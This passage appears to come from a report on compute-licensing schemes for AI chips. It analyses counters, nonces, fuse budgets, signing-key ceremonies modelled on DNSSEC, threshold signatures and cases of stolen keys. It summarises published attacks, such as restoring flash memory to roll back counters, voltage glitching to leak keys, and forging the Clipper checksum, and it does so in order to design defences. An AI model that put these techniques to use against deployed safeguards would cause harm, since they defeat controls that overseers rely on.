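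One early electricity meter stored only the serial number of the last code entered, so a customer could top it up forever by entering the same two codes in turn. Each modern STS code contains the time of its creation, counted in minutes from a base date. According to Buffalo City, a South African municipality, the meter stores the last 50 of these times and rejects any code older than the oldest. A householder can therefore enter recent codes out of order. Petrie's chip doesn't allow this, so an owner who loads licence 9 before licence 8 can no longer use licence 8.

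The STS time field counts minutes in 24 bits, enough for nearly 32 years, and it ran out on November 24, 2024. After that date, meters would have rejected new codes as old. According to the STS Association, clearing the meters' memories would have fixed this but made old codes valid again, so each meter also needed a new key. Days before the deadline, the South African utility Eskom still had to update about 2 million of its 6.9 million meters, according to Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover*.

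A compute issuer could avoid running out of numbers by using longer ones. It would still have to avoid clearing a chip's record, because that would make every old licence under the same key work again. Petrie's security blocks have the public key in their permanent wiring, so they could never safely clear the record.

### Restoring an old record

The record of used licences is only as secure as the memory that holds it, and an owner can easily rewrite ordinary flash memory. If the chip signs the record, the owner can't forge one, but can still copy the record, use a licence, and then restore the copy. The restored record doesn't list the licence, so the chip accepts it again.

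Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, demonstrated this kind of attack on a phone that limited wrong passcode attempts. Skorobogatov removed the flash memory chip and restored its earlier contents to get round the limit. All the parts were cheap and came from ordinary electronics distributors.

Some memory manufacturers have since added monotonic counters to their flash chips. The computer's processor compares the counter with a number in its encrypted data, and a mismatch shows that the data is old. The flash chip authenticates its replies with a secret key. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) carried out the first public security tests of these counters in ordinary PCs. They first restored old memory contents on nine computers. Seven detected the old data, including some that used other protections, but two AMD desktops without such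 counters did not.

The team also found two ways to bypass the counters. Disturbing the voltage of flash chips from Winbond, a leading supplier, made them leak the key that authenticates the counter. AMD's controllers did not check that the counter had gone up after sending the command to increase it. With cheap hardware and physical access, the team could restore old memory contents as often as they liked, which cut the worst-case time for guessing a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. By publication, none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws, though Microsoft had agreed to recommend longer PINs.

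A chip owner could use the same method to renew one compute licence indefinitely. They would have to modify every circuit board, but the equipment would cost very little compared with the roughly $100,000 per chip available to Petrie's billion-dollar project. This is a strong reason to keep the counter on the same piece of silicon as the licence check, where there is no external connection to intercept.

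The chip should also confirm that the counter has gone up before it starts work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may cut the power at a chosen moment. If the chip started work before updating the counter, the owner could get some work done, cut the power before the update, and still have the licence. Petrie's chip prevents this by recording the licence first, although an honest owner could lose a licence if the power failed just after it was recorded.

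Finally, the counter must stop at its maximum. The standard for flash counters does not specify what happens there, and Werling and colleagues found that counters on chips from three manufacturers went back to zero. Reaching the maximum took four to six weeks of incrementing the counter continuously.

### The fuse budget

A chip can write each bit of fuse or antifuse memory only once and can't reverse it, so this memory works well as a counter. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each licence. A chip could then accept only as many licences as it has unused bits, and Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has suitable memory but don't specify how much is free. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that regulators can't add licensing to chips in use unless those chips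 already have certain firmware.

Every update must burn at least one bit, however the count is encoded, so a chip with 100 spare bits can record at most 100 licences. To cover five years, or 1,826 days, each licence would have to last about 18 days. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of spare bits, assuming that the chip runs continuously at two billion cycles a second.

| Spare bits | Length of each licence | Allowance in clock cycles |
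|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 100 | 18 days | 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 316 | 5.8 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 1,826 | 1 day | 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

Petrie's example licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would therefore need about 316 bits. Daily licences would need nearly 2,000 bits, which are easy to include in a new chip but probably not available in an old one.

These figures do not allow for restarts. The chip loses its remaining allowance at power-off, so each restart uses up another licence and fuse. A machine that restarted every week would exhaust 100 fuses in less than two years. The chip would then have to refuse all further licences because it could no longer record them, making it useless even to an honest owner.

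The issuer would also have to number licences separately for each chip. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, each new licence an operator receives has a higher number than the last, whichever chip it is for. If the operator had a thousand chips, one round of renewals would raise the number by a thousand, far more than a row of 100 fuses could record.

Longer licences use fewer fuses but delay enforcement. If the issuer stops signing, a chip with an 18-day licence can run for up to 18 more days, or about nine on average if the chips renewed at different times. For 10,000 chips, the maximum is 180,000 chip-days of work, which 100,000 chips would complete in less than two days. The delay might be tolerable if one owner breaks the rules, but it would be much more serious if governments wanted to halt dangerous training everywhere at once.

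Someone who smuggles a chip has to unplug it, so a chip that loses its allowance at power-off will arrive with none, however long its last licence was. The smuggler can then use only licences that nobody has loaded yet, so for smuggled chips the number of these spare licences matters more than how long each one lasts.

### Answering a fresh nonce

A chip with no secure memory for a counter can use random nonces instead. It accepts a licence only if the licence contains the nonce from its latest request, then discards that nonce. Petrie's 2024 paper offers this as a fallback for firmware, while the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design use it as their main defence.

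The design fails if a nonce repeats, because the old licence would work again. Petrie calculates the risk for 128-bit nonces assuming 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> past licences. The printed calculation multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years, which gives only 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>; the stated total requires 10,000 blocks per chip. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any past licence is about 10<sup>−25</sup> with the larger total and 10<sup>−26</sup> with the smaller. Even if all ten billion blocks drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance that any of those nonces matched one of the 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> past licences would be about one in six million.

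Nonce length does matter, though. With 64-bit nonces and the larger total, an attacker drawing one nonce a second on a single block could expect a match in about six days.

All of this assumes that every nonce is equally likely. The blocks would get their random numbers from ring oscillators, small loops of circuitry whose timing varies slightly with electrical noise. An attacker might be able to make these numbers more predictable, for example by controlling the temperature or the power supply. If an attacker restricted every block on a chip to the same million or so values (2<sup>20</sup>), and each of a thousand blocks received two licences a day, the chip's own past licences would cover about three-quarters of those values after two years. Adding a block ID to the signed message would stop one block from using another's licences. Petrie proposes combining several random sources, so that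 the result stays unpredictable as long as one independent source does, but sources that share a power supply may not be independent.

Petrie also proposes some blocks with no random number generator. Each would form its nonce from its own ID and a count of the licences it has used, stored in antifuses. Daily licences over five years would require about 2,000 antifuse bits per block, or two million for a chip with a thousand such blocks. Writing these bits takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable this supply. The count and nonce would then stay the same, and the last licence would work again. A block could prevent this by checking that the new bit has burned before it grants any work, the kind of check that AMD's controllers lacked.

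A random nonce doesn't identify the chip that generated it. The main type of security block holds no secret, so it cannot prove which chip it belongs to. An approved owner could therefore submit nonces from smuggled chips as if they came from the owner's own chips. The issuer can limit the damage by capping each owner's licences, so that licences used on smuggled chips leave fewer for the approved ones. To prevent it altogether, the chip would have to sign its requests with a device key, which designers would then have to protect.

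### Guessing a licence made of secret bits

Fresh nonces can help an attacker against Petrie's non-cryptographic variant, in which each licence reveals 50 of a block's 10,000 secret bits. If the attacker knows half the bits and gets a new nonce after every failed guess, a successful guess takes about 20 days on average, rather than the year that Petrie estimates.

Petrie assumes that 100 licences would reveal half the bits. That is pessimistic, because random requests overlap and on average would reveal only 39%. But the owner can obtain more licences by restarting the chip, and the protection then falls quickly. If the attacker knows a share p of the bits, the chance of getting all 50 right is ((1 + p)/2)<sup>50</sup>, which gives these figures:

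| Licences used | Share of bits known | Average guesses | Time at one guess a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 68 million | 2.2 years |
| 138 | 50% | 1.8 million | 20 days |
| 200 | 63% | 25,000 | 7 hours |

The simplest remedy is for the chip to keep the same nonce until it receives a valid licence for it. With half the bits known, a typical nonce would then take about six months to guess on average and a year at most. The chip would have to retain the nonce when it lost power, or an attacker could keep restarting it until it produced a nonce that was easy to guess.

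A block with a small fuse counter could do better still by using 50 previously unused bits for each licence. Its 10,000 bits would last for 200 licences. Earlier licences would not help an attacker, who would have to search 2<sup>50</sup> possibilities. At one guess a second, that would take about 36 million years.

### Stockpiling

Utilities look for electricity theft by comparing the power flowing to a group of about 30 houses with the codes sold to those houses. The difference is only a rough guide to theft because customers hoard codes, much as a chip owner might hoard numbered licences. A compute issuer could similarly compare a data centre's electricity use with its licences. Ansari considers such coarse power monitoring possible now.

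In the proof of use that Petrie recommends, the chip's attestation would include the highest licence number the chip has accepted, so the issuer could check whether the owner had loaded the earlier licences. An owner hoarding licences would gain nothing by presenting an old attestation, since it would show fewer licences used. They could benefit from forging a new one, so the scheme depends on the device key staying secret. If the issuer allowed one spare 18-day licence per chip, an owner who was refused further licences could keep using the chip for up to 36 days.

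O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock as another solution, which would let the chip reject expired licences. The clock would need a battery to keep running while the chip was unplugged, and protection against attempts by the owner to slow it down.

Random nonces prevent most stockpiling, because the issuer cannot sign a licence for a nonce that the chip has not yet generated. Owners could still stockpile licences in two cases. Petrie's blocks add each new licence to their remaining allowance, so an owner could load many in a row unless the block capped the total or the issuer limited the rate. In the blocks that count licences instead of drawing random numbers, the owner can predict future nonces and request licences for them early, so the issuer would have to refuse to sign more than one or two ahead.

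Nonces also prevent honest operators from keeping spare licences, so after a power cut every chip in a data centre would need a new licence from the issuer before it could work. Longer-lasting licences would not help if the power failed while the connection to the issuer was down. The data centre also has to send the nonces to the issuer, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes per chip. The operator of an isolated data centre may worry that this apparently random data could conceal secrets.

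### Allowance lost at power-off

Letting chips keep their unused allowance through a restart would be fairer to honest owners. However, it would require permanent memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot, which is harder to provide than a counter that only goes up. Flash memory also wears out if the chip updates it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the remaining allowance about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last save when the electricity fails.

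An owner who disabled the capacitor could run the chip for 59 minutes, cut the power before the hourly save, and repeat this indefinitely. The chip can prevent this by deducting each hour from the licence before that hour's work begins. An honest owner would then lose at most an hour per restart, instead of an average of nine days with an 18-day licence.

Starting from zero is cruder but hard to exploit. One model of South African electricity meter instead jumped to maximum credit when the supply fell from 220 to 180 volts. Young people in Soweto noticed and began throwing steel chains over the 11,000-volt lines to credit every meter in the neighbourhood. The manufacturer had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters and nearly went bankrupt.

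## Who holds the licence-signing key and how it is kept

Counters and nonces stop an owner from reusing an old licence, but they do not protect against a thief who has the licence-signing key. The issuer must also avoid losing the key, because nobody could then renew a licence and every chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Petrie therefore lists destroying the keys as an attack alongside stealing them. Guarding against either loss or theft makes the other more likely, since extra copies make the key harder to lose but easier to steal.

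The best-documented precedent is the key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can tell if someone has altered a DNS answer. The signatures form a chain that leads up to one private key, the root key-signing key (KSK). IANA, an arm of the non-profit ICANN, keeps this key. Software around the world stores the matching public key, much as AI chips would store the licence issuer's public key.

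### The ceremony

IANA generates and uses the DNS root key only at formal ceremonies. Kühne reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that these usually take place every three months, in either El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. The key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a private key without revealing it. These HSMs never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

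IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describe how a signing ceremony works:

1. An administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers give access to the HSM, a laptop and a set of locked deposit boxes.
3. Three of seven "crypto officers" unlock their boxes and take out the smart cards that activate the HSM.
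4. The team starts the laptop from a read-only disc, connects the HSM and loads the signing requests from a USB drive.
5. The signing program checks the requests and displays what it is about to sign, and the HSM then signs.

The crypto officers come from outside IANA, ICANN and Verisign, the company that handles the daily signing. Three must stay in the room while the HSM is active. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives every smart card the same PIN and prints it, so the protection comes from physical control of the cards.

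Opening the safes and activating the HSM takes at least seven people. IANA calculates that if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance that a dishonest group could do this is below one in a million. The crypto officers account for only part of this protection. There are seven of them, and the chance that at least three are dishonest is 0.38%. Two people hold each of the two safe controller jobs, and the chance that both jobs have at least one dishonest holder is about 1%, which brings the combined chance to one in 28,000. The conspirators also need an administrator and a witness. If three people held each of those jobs, the chance would fall to one in 1.4 million. Multiplying these chances is valid only if each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's.

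IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, logs and footage from three cameras for the ceremony of August 12, 2026, along with a copy of the laptop's operating system. A licence issuer could publish the same kinds of records for its own key ceremonies, and rival governments could send witnesses. The witnesses could confirm that nobody carried the key out of the room, but they couldn't see inside the HSM, so they would still have to trust its manufacturer and the laboratory that tested it.

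### What an HSM certificate covers

Laboratories test HSMs against FIPS 140-3, an American federal standard in which NIST describes four levels of increasing security. The table draws on *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) by atsec, a company that tests such devices.

| Level | Operator login | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None required | Production-grade components |
| 2 | By role or identity | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
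| 3 | By identity | Strong enclosure that resists probing and reacts if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Multi-factor | Reacts to intrusion anywhere in its envelope, and resists fault injection |

atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) adds some details that matter for a shared key. From level 3, people who enter separate parts of a key must do so over a protected channel, and at level 4 they also need multi-factor login. A level 3 device can rely on testing to show that abnormal temperatures and voltages don't compromise it, whereas a level 4 device needs active protection.

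IANA no longer requires level 4, although it would be the natural choice against a nation state. Its policy accepts level 4 under the older FIPS 140-2 or level 3 under the new standard. IANA revised the policy in 2024 to allow a different make of HSM, and ICANN says the upgrade to new HSMs required a new root key. An issuer whose public key was wired into a million chips couldn't switch to a new key. Before chip production began, it would need a guarantee that it could safely move the private key to another manufacturer's HSM.

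No certificate level covers misuse by authorised people. An HSM signs whatever its operators submit, so a corrupt official could obtain licences for smuggled chips without seeing the key.

### Backups and the loss of the key

When IANA generates a root key, it makes encrypted copies on smart cards or backup HSMs, two for each site, and seals them in tamper-evident bags. Its own staff carry the copies between sites. IANA can't use the key until every copy has arrived. If anyone loses track of a copy in transit, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. To restore a backup, IANA also needs a second key, which it has divided among seven outsiders so that any five can rebuild it. Each outsider must prove once a year that they still have their share.

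Total loss of the root key-signing key would be serious for the DNS but recoverable. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) assumes that Verisign would already have at least 33 days of signatures. IANA would publish a replacement key within 48 hours and give DNS software operators at least 30 days to install it.

Under a firmware scheme, the manufacturer could similarly send out an update containing a new public key. The public key in Petrie's security blocks can't be replaced because it is permanently wired in. If every copy of the private key were lost, a million chips worth tens of billions of dollars would stop within days and never run again. A hostile state might put a great deal of effort into causing that. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the private key in several distant places.

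Designers could also wire the public half of a standby key into the chip and store its private half elsewhere. Kühne reports that IANA was considering a standby key for the DNS, and that the difficulty was protecting a second site as well as the first without exposing both to the same disaster. A standby key also gives thieves a second target, because the chip would accept a licence signed with either key.

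### Splitting the key among several holders

IANA's three crypto officers unlock an HSM that contains the whole root key, so a flaw in that HSM could expose the key. Threshold signing removes this weakness because each holder keeps one share of the key, and a set number of holders sign together without bringing their shares into one place.

The method starts with secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Three points determine a parabola. To let any three of five holders use a private key d, a dealer picks random numbers a and b and computes f(x) = d + ax + bx<sup>2</sup>. Each holder receives one of the five values f(1) to f(5). Two holders who compare their shares learn nothing about d, because every possible d fits a parabola through their two points.

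The toy curve from the earlier example has order 19 and private key 7. If a = 4 and b = 2, the five shares modulo 19 are 13, 4, 18, 17 and 1. The first three holders could recover the key by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results, which gives 39 − 12 + 18 = 45, or 7 modulo 19. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part.

Anyone who rebuilt the key like this could copy it, so the holders should sign without rebuilding it. This is easiest with Schnorr signatures, a relative of ECDSA, in which signing only involves adding and multiplying by public numbers. The steps are as follows, with made-up values for the one-time numbers and the hash:

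1. Each holder picks a secret one-time number (2, 6 and 4) and shows the others that multiple of the starting point G. The three points add up to R = 12G = (0, 11).
2. Everyone hashes R together with the licence and the public key to get a number e, here 5.
3. Each holder multiplies e by their multiplier and their share, and adds their one-time number. The results modulo 19 are 7, 3 and 18.
4. They add these to get s = 28, which leaves 9. The signature is R and s.

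The chip accepts the signature if sG equals R + eQ, where Q is the public key, (0, 6). Here 9G and (0, 11) + 5Q both equal (7, 6). The one-time numbers hide the shares, so the holders can use the same shares to sign the next licence. Real protocols add a safeguard against a dishonest holder who waits to see the others' points before choosing their own.

The holders can generate the key without a trusted dealer. Each picks a random number and deals shares of it to everyone else. Each then adds up the shares they received, and the sum is their share of a private key that nobody has ever known.

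ECDSA, which Petrie's main design uses, is harder to split. Its signing formula multiplies the private key by the inverse of the one-time number, and both must stay secret, so the holders have to exchange several rounds of messages. Cryptocurrency firms use these protocols, but in 2023 the security company Fireblocks found flaws in popular versions that let an attacker who controlled one participant extract the whole key. Designers who have not yet finalised the circuit could avoid the problem by choosing Schnorr signatures, although a quantum computer would break those too.

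### Separate signatures

Alternatively, each holder can have an ordinary key and sign separately. In the firmware design, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The chip would store every regulator's public key and count the valid signatures. With three 64-byte signatures per licence, a chip with a thousand security blocks would need 192 kB of signatures per renewal, instead of the 64 kB that one signature per licence would take.

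Separate signatures show who approved each licence, while a threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part. Separate signatures also let each state use its own national standard, and they suit quantum-resistant methods, since hash-based signatures in particular have no simple arithmetic that holders could divide among themselves.

Threshold signing handles changes in membership better than separate signatures do. The holders can issue new shares of the same private key to a new group, and the chips need no change. The old holders must delete their shares, or enough of them could still sign. With separate signatures, every chip needs a new public key for each new member, which is impossible if the keys are in the wiring. An agreement between states may well gain and lose members during the five years or more that a chip is in use. That favours threshold signing for circuit-based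 schemes, perhaps with a signed record of who took part in each signature.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose five holders each have a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being unavailable, all independently. The table gives the chance that attackers control enough holders to forge licences, and the chance that too few holders are available to sign.

| Holders needed | Forgery possible | Signing impossible |
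|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A three-of-five threshold makes forgery and a missed renewal equally unlikely. If availability varied independently from one renewal to the next, an issuer that signed twice a day would miss a renewal about once every 14 months. With a five-of-five threshold, the chance of forgery would fall to one in 3.2 million because all five key holders would have to be compromised, but the issuer would miss a renewal every two or three days.

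A compromise usually does more harm than an equally likely missed renewal. A missed renewal usually ends when a holder comes back, and it wouldn't affect chips whose licences have a few days in reserve. A compromise lasts until someone notices it, and attackers can compromise the holders one at a time over several years. An issuer whose chips can tolerate short delays should probably prefer a four-of-five threshold.

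The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. The holders might all buy the same HSM or run the same signing software, and one flaw would then expose them all. A 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the risk of forgery under three-of-five from 0.12% to 1.1%. Requiring all five holders to sign would only reduce it to 1%, so using different equipment at each site would improve security more than raising the threshold.

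The root key's history shows how holders can become unavailable at the same time. On the 5% assumption, the chance that fewer than three of seven crypto officers can attend is one in 166,000, or once in about 41,000 years at four ceremonies a year. It happened after ten years, in April 2020, when the pandemic kept all the outside representatives away and four of them handed their credentials to staff. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* acknowledges that spreading these people around the world, which lowers the risk in normal times, made the ceremony so difficult.

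The emergency measures kept the DNS running but weakened the protection against collusion. Employees of one organisation, living around one city, now had four credentials, and three were enough to activate the HSM. ICANN gave the credentials to different people, streamed the ceremony and had the outside representatives follow it remotely. A treaty on compute licences would need to settle such emergency rules in advance, because a government might otherwise create an emergency to use them.

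Equipment can also fail. Two months earlier, a safe's lock had jammed the day before a ceremony, and workers spent about 20 hours drilling the safe open.

### Signing two billion licences a day

Petrie's example of a million chips with a thousand security blocks each requires two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A fast commercial HSM can produce around 20,000 elliptic-curve signatures a second, so a few of them could handle the average load. But if a data centre with 100,000 chips lost power, it would need 100 million new licences at once, and issuing them at the average rate would take 72 minutes.

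The greater problem is that an HSM working at this pace has to be online and sign automatically, so an intruder who controlled the computers that send it requests could get licences signed without stealing the key. The root key is used for only one afternoon a quarter, and the device holding it is otherwise kept switched off in a safe.

A firmware scheme could keep its key offline in the same way. A million chips that each used one numbered licence every 18 days would need about five million licences a quarter, which one fast HSM could sign in a few minutes at a ceremony. The issuer would then release each licence when it was due. IANA likewise signed nine months' worth of material in advance in 2020. The unreleased licences would need protection too, but a thief who took them could run the chips for only one quarter. Signing in advance wouldn't work for Petrie's security blocks, because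 each licence has to answer a fresh nonce.

The DNS limits use of the root key by delegating most signing to working keys. Verisign generates these keys, IANA signs them with the root key at the ceremony, and Verisign then uses them to sign the root zone's contents. IANA doesn't allow anyone to have a role in controlling both the root key and the working keys. Each root key signature lasts at most 21 days, after which the working key loses its authority unless IANA has supplied a newer signature.

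A compute issuer could likewise keep a main key in a safe and use it to certify working keys. The chip would check two signatures, the main key's on the certificate and the working key's on the licence. A chip without a trustworthy clock can't tell when a certificate has expired, but if licences are numbered, the certificate could instead limit the working key to a range of numbers, such as licences 31 to 35 for each chip. A stolen working key would then allow at most 90 days of use per chip. Security blocks that rely on random nonces have no counter or clock on which to base such a limit, so a stolen working key would be almost as useful against them as the main key.

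### One signature for many licences

For those blocks, a better solution is to sign many licences at once with a hash tree. If there are eight licences, the issuer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. It signs only this last hash. To check licence 3, a block needs the signature, the hash of licence 4, the combined hash of licences 1 and 2, and the combined hash of licences 5 to 8. It can then recompute the last hash and check the signature on it. Doubling the number of licences adds only one 32-byte hash to each.

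| New tree | Licences per tree | Signatures per day | Extra data per licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 billion | 0 bytes |
| Every second | 23,000 | 86,400 | 480 bytes |
| Every minute | 1.4 million | 1,440 | 672 bytes |
| Every 12 hours | 1 billion | 2 | 960 bytes |

With only two signings a day, officials could attend each one in person and keep the key offline in between. But a chip that restarted just after a signing would wait nearly 12 hours for its next licence. Signing a tree every minute would avoid that wait but would have to be automatic. The most practical arrangement is probably for automatic HSMs in several countries to jointly sign one tree a minute, using threshold signing. An intruder would then have to break into several HSMs at the same time.

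Each holder must see the licences and rebuild the tree before signing. Otherwise a dishonest operator could add licences for smuggled chips, and the holders would unknowingly approve them. The nonces alone for a 12-hour tree come to 16 gigabytes, which is manageable.

Hash trees also make LMS, the quantum-resistant method with a limited number of signatures per key, far more practical. A million-signature key would last 45 seconds at the full rate, but two years if hash trees cut the rate to one signature a minute. Backing up such a key is risky because a restored copy may lack an up-to-date record of which one-time keys have been used.

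### Retiring the key

IANA plans to replace the root key every three years and to publish each new key about two years before the change, but the first two keys each signed for about eight years. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the latest change to October 11, 2026. A replaced key stays in reserve for 30 days. IANA then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site and keeps no archive copy.

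Destroying the old key is important because devices may continue to trust it. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* shows that about 3.5% of the systems that report which root keys they trust still listed the original 2010 key years after its retirement. Slow adoption of a new key is also a danger. In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of reporting systems had adopted the latest key. If 5% of a million AI chips missed such a change, 50,000 would stop working.

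Petrie would give each batch of chips its own key, mainly to limit the damage if a key is stolen. Each key could also be retired when the last chip in its batch goes out of use. With one batch a year and chips that last five years, the issuer would be guarding five or six keys at any time. It would also have to decide when to destroy each key, since doing so would disable any chips from that batch still in use.

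### Manufacturer, regulator or several states

The manufacturer would be the easiest choice of issuer, because it already guards a firmware-signing key and has servers that reach its customers. In a firmware scheme, it could bypass the licence check with its own firmware even without the licence-signing key, so giving it that key adds less risk than it seems to. Petrie still advises against making the manufacturer the issuer, because a company may not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. A manufacturer also loses future sales if it refuses a large buyer. Petrie would let the manufacturer distribute licences that a regulator has approved.

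A national regulator has fewer commercial conflicts and a clearer legal mandate. But foreign buyers would depend on another government's permission every time they renewed a licence. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, since many states would refuse to give anyone such concentrated geopolitical leverage.

Several states could each hold part of the key, but no prototype exists, and Ansari rates this kind of multiparty control as speculative. Nobody has worked out how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, or what happens when one of them doesn't respond. Treating silence as consent would mean a state couldn't stop dangerous training by withholding its signature, while treating it as refusal would let states use delay as pressure.

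Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments could reduce any one party's control over the off-switch. A majority rule would reduce it, but a unanimity rule would increase it. A licensed chip stops when approval is missing, so if all five states in a group must sign, any one of them can shut down the chips of the other four. If only three of the five must sign, it takes three states refusing together to shut down the chips. A state will want a high threshold if it fears secret training by its rivals, and a low one if it fears losing its own chips.

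Alliances complicate this further. Suppose three of the five states are allies and the other two belong to a rival bloc. Under a three-of-five rule, the larger bloc can license its own chips and refuse everyone else's. Under a four-of-five rule, each bloc needs the other's cooperation, so neither can block the other's chips without risking retaliation against its own. That might be stable, but a serious quarrel could shut down both blocs' chips.

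*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by a deployed AI agent vote on whether it may keep running, with the result issued as a signed compute licence. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so five supporters who give 4 each together score 100 and outvote one objector who gives 36. A separately certified safety limit caps the compute that the vote can release. The proposal excludes catastrophic or irreversible harms, which are the main reason for wanting a licence on training. Someone would also still have to hold the signing key and respect the result.

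### The kill-switch objection

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. Reber argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent vulnerability, which hackers and hostile states would find and use. Customers can choose whether to turn on a phone's remote-wipe feature, but they could not remove a kill switch from the hardware. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. TRT World reports that the regulator also questioned Nvidia about location checks, and that Nvidia firmly denies these checks could give the United States access to secure systems.

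Critics of hardware controls often cite the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it so that officials could decrypt calls, and two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Splitting the keys did little to reassure customers, because both agencies were part of the same government and the encryption method was classified. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access without stealing a key, by forging a 16-bit checksum, which took about 65,000 tries.

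CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls the Clipper chip infamous, but argues that good designs need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. A compute licence doesn't give its issuer access to the owner's data. The manufacturer could publish the design of the checking circuit, and foreign governments could take sample chips apart to confirm that the circuit matches. Petrie explicitly aims to stop attackers from using the security blocks to leak data or block legitimate work. For programmable hardware, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes that several parties sign each firmware update, so that no government could change the rules alone.

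These measures address the charge of secrecy well, but they do less to address the objection that someone else can stop the owner's chips. A licence is meant to give someone that power, and publishing the design doesn't change this. Dividing the key among states helps only if the buyer's government and its allies have enough votes to prevent a hostile refusal to issue a licence.

Nvidia's argument about hackers also applies less to licences than to a remote "off" command. A hacker who stole the licence-signing key could use it to make chips run, but not to stop them. Stopping them would require destroying every copy of the key or keeping the issuer offline until the allowances ran out. With half-day allowances, a day-long outage would be enough. Petrie's suggestion of licences that last for days would give the issuer time to recover, but a ban would also take days to take effect.

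None of this is likely to persuade China. When President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there, which need no licence to run, TRT World noted that analysts already questioned whether the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them.

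## Detecting a stolen signing key and recovering from it

Safes, HSMs and threshold signing make a licence-signing key harder to steal, but an issuer also needs a plan for detecting a theft, stopping the thief's licences from working and keeping honest owners' chips running. No compute-licensing key is known to exist, so there are no known thefts of one. Thieves have taken or misused similar keys several times, including at some of the largest technology companies.

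### How earlier thefts came to light

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs the digital certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed a break-in there for the Dutch government. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1, and made the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar kept its private keys in an HSM, but staff had activated keys with smart cards, so anyone who controlled the servers could get the HSM to sign without extracting the keys.

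DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on July 19, when an automatic test that had been broken started working again and reported certificates that didn't match the office records. The company revoked the ones it knew about and thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for google.com. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. On August 28 a Gmail user posted on a support forum about a warning from Chrome, which made extra checks on Google's own certificates.

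The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally stored on the compromised servers. Since nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, browser makers stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates, and the company was bankrupt by September 20. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately.

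The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to sign its own login tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work on business and government accounts too. From May 2023 the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the chip export controls.

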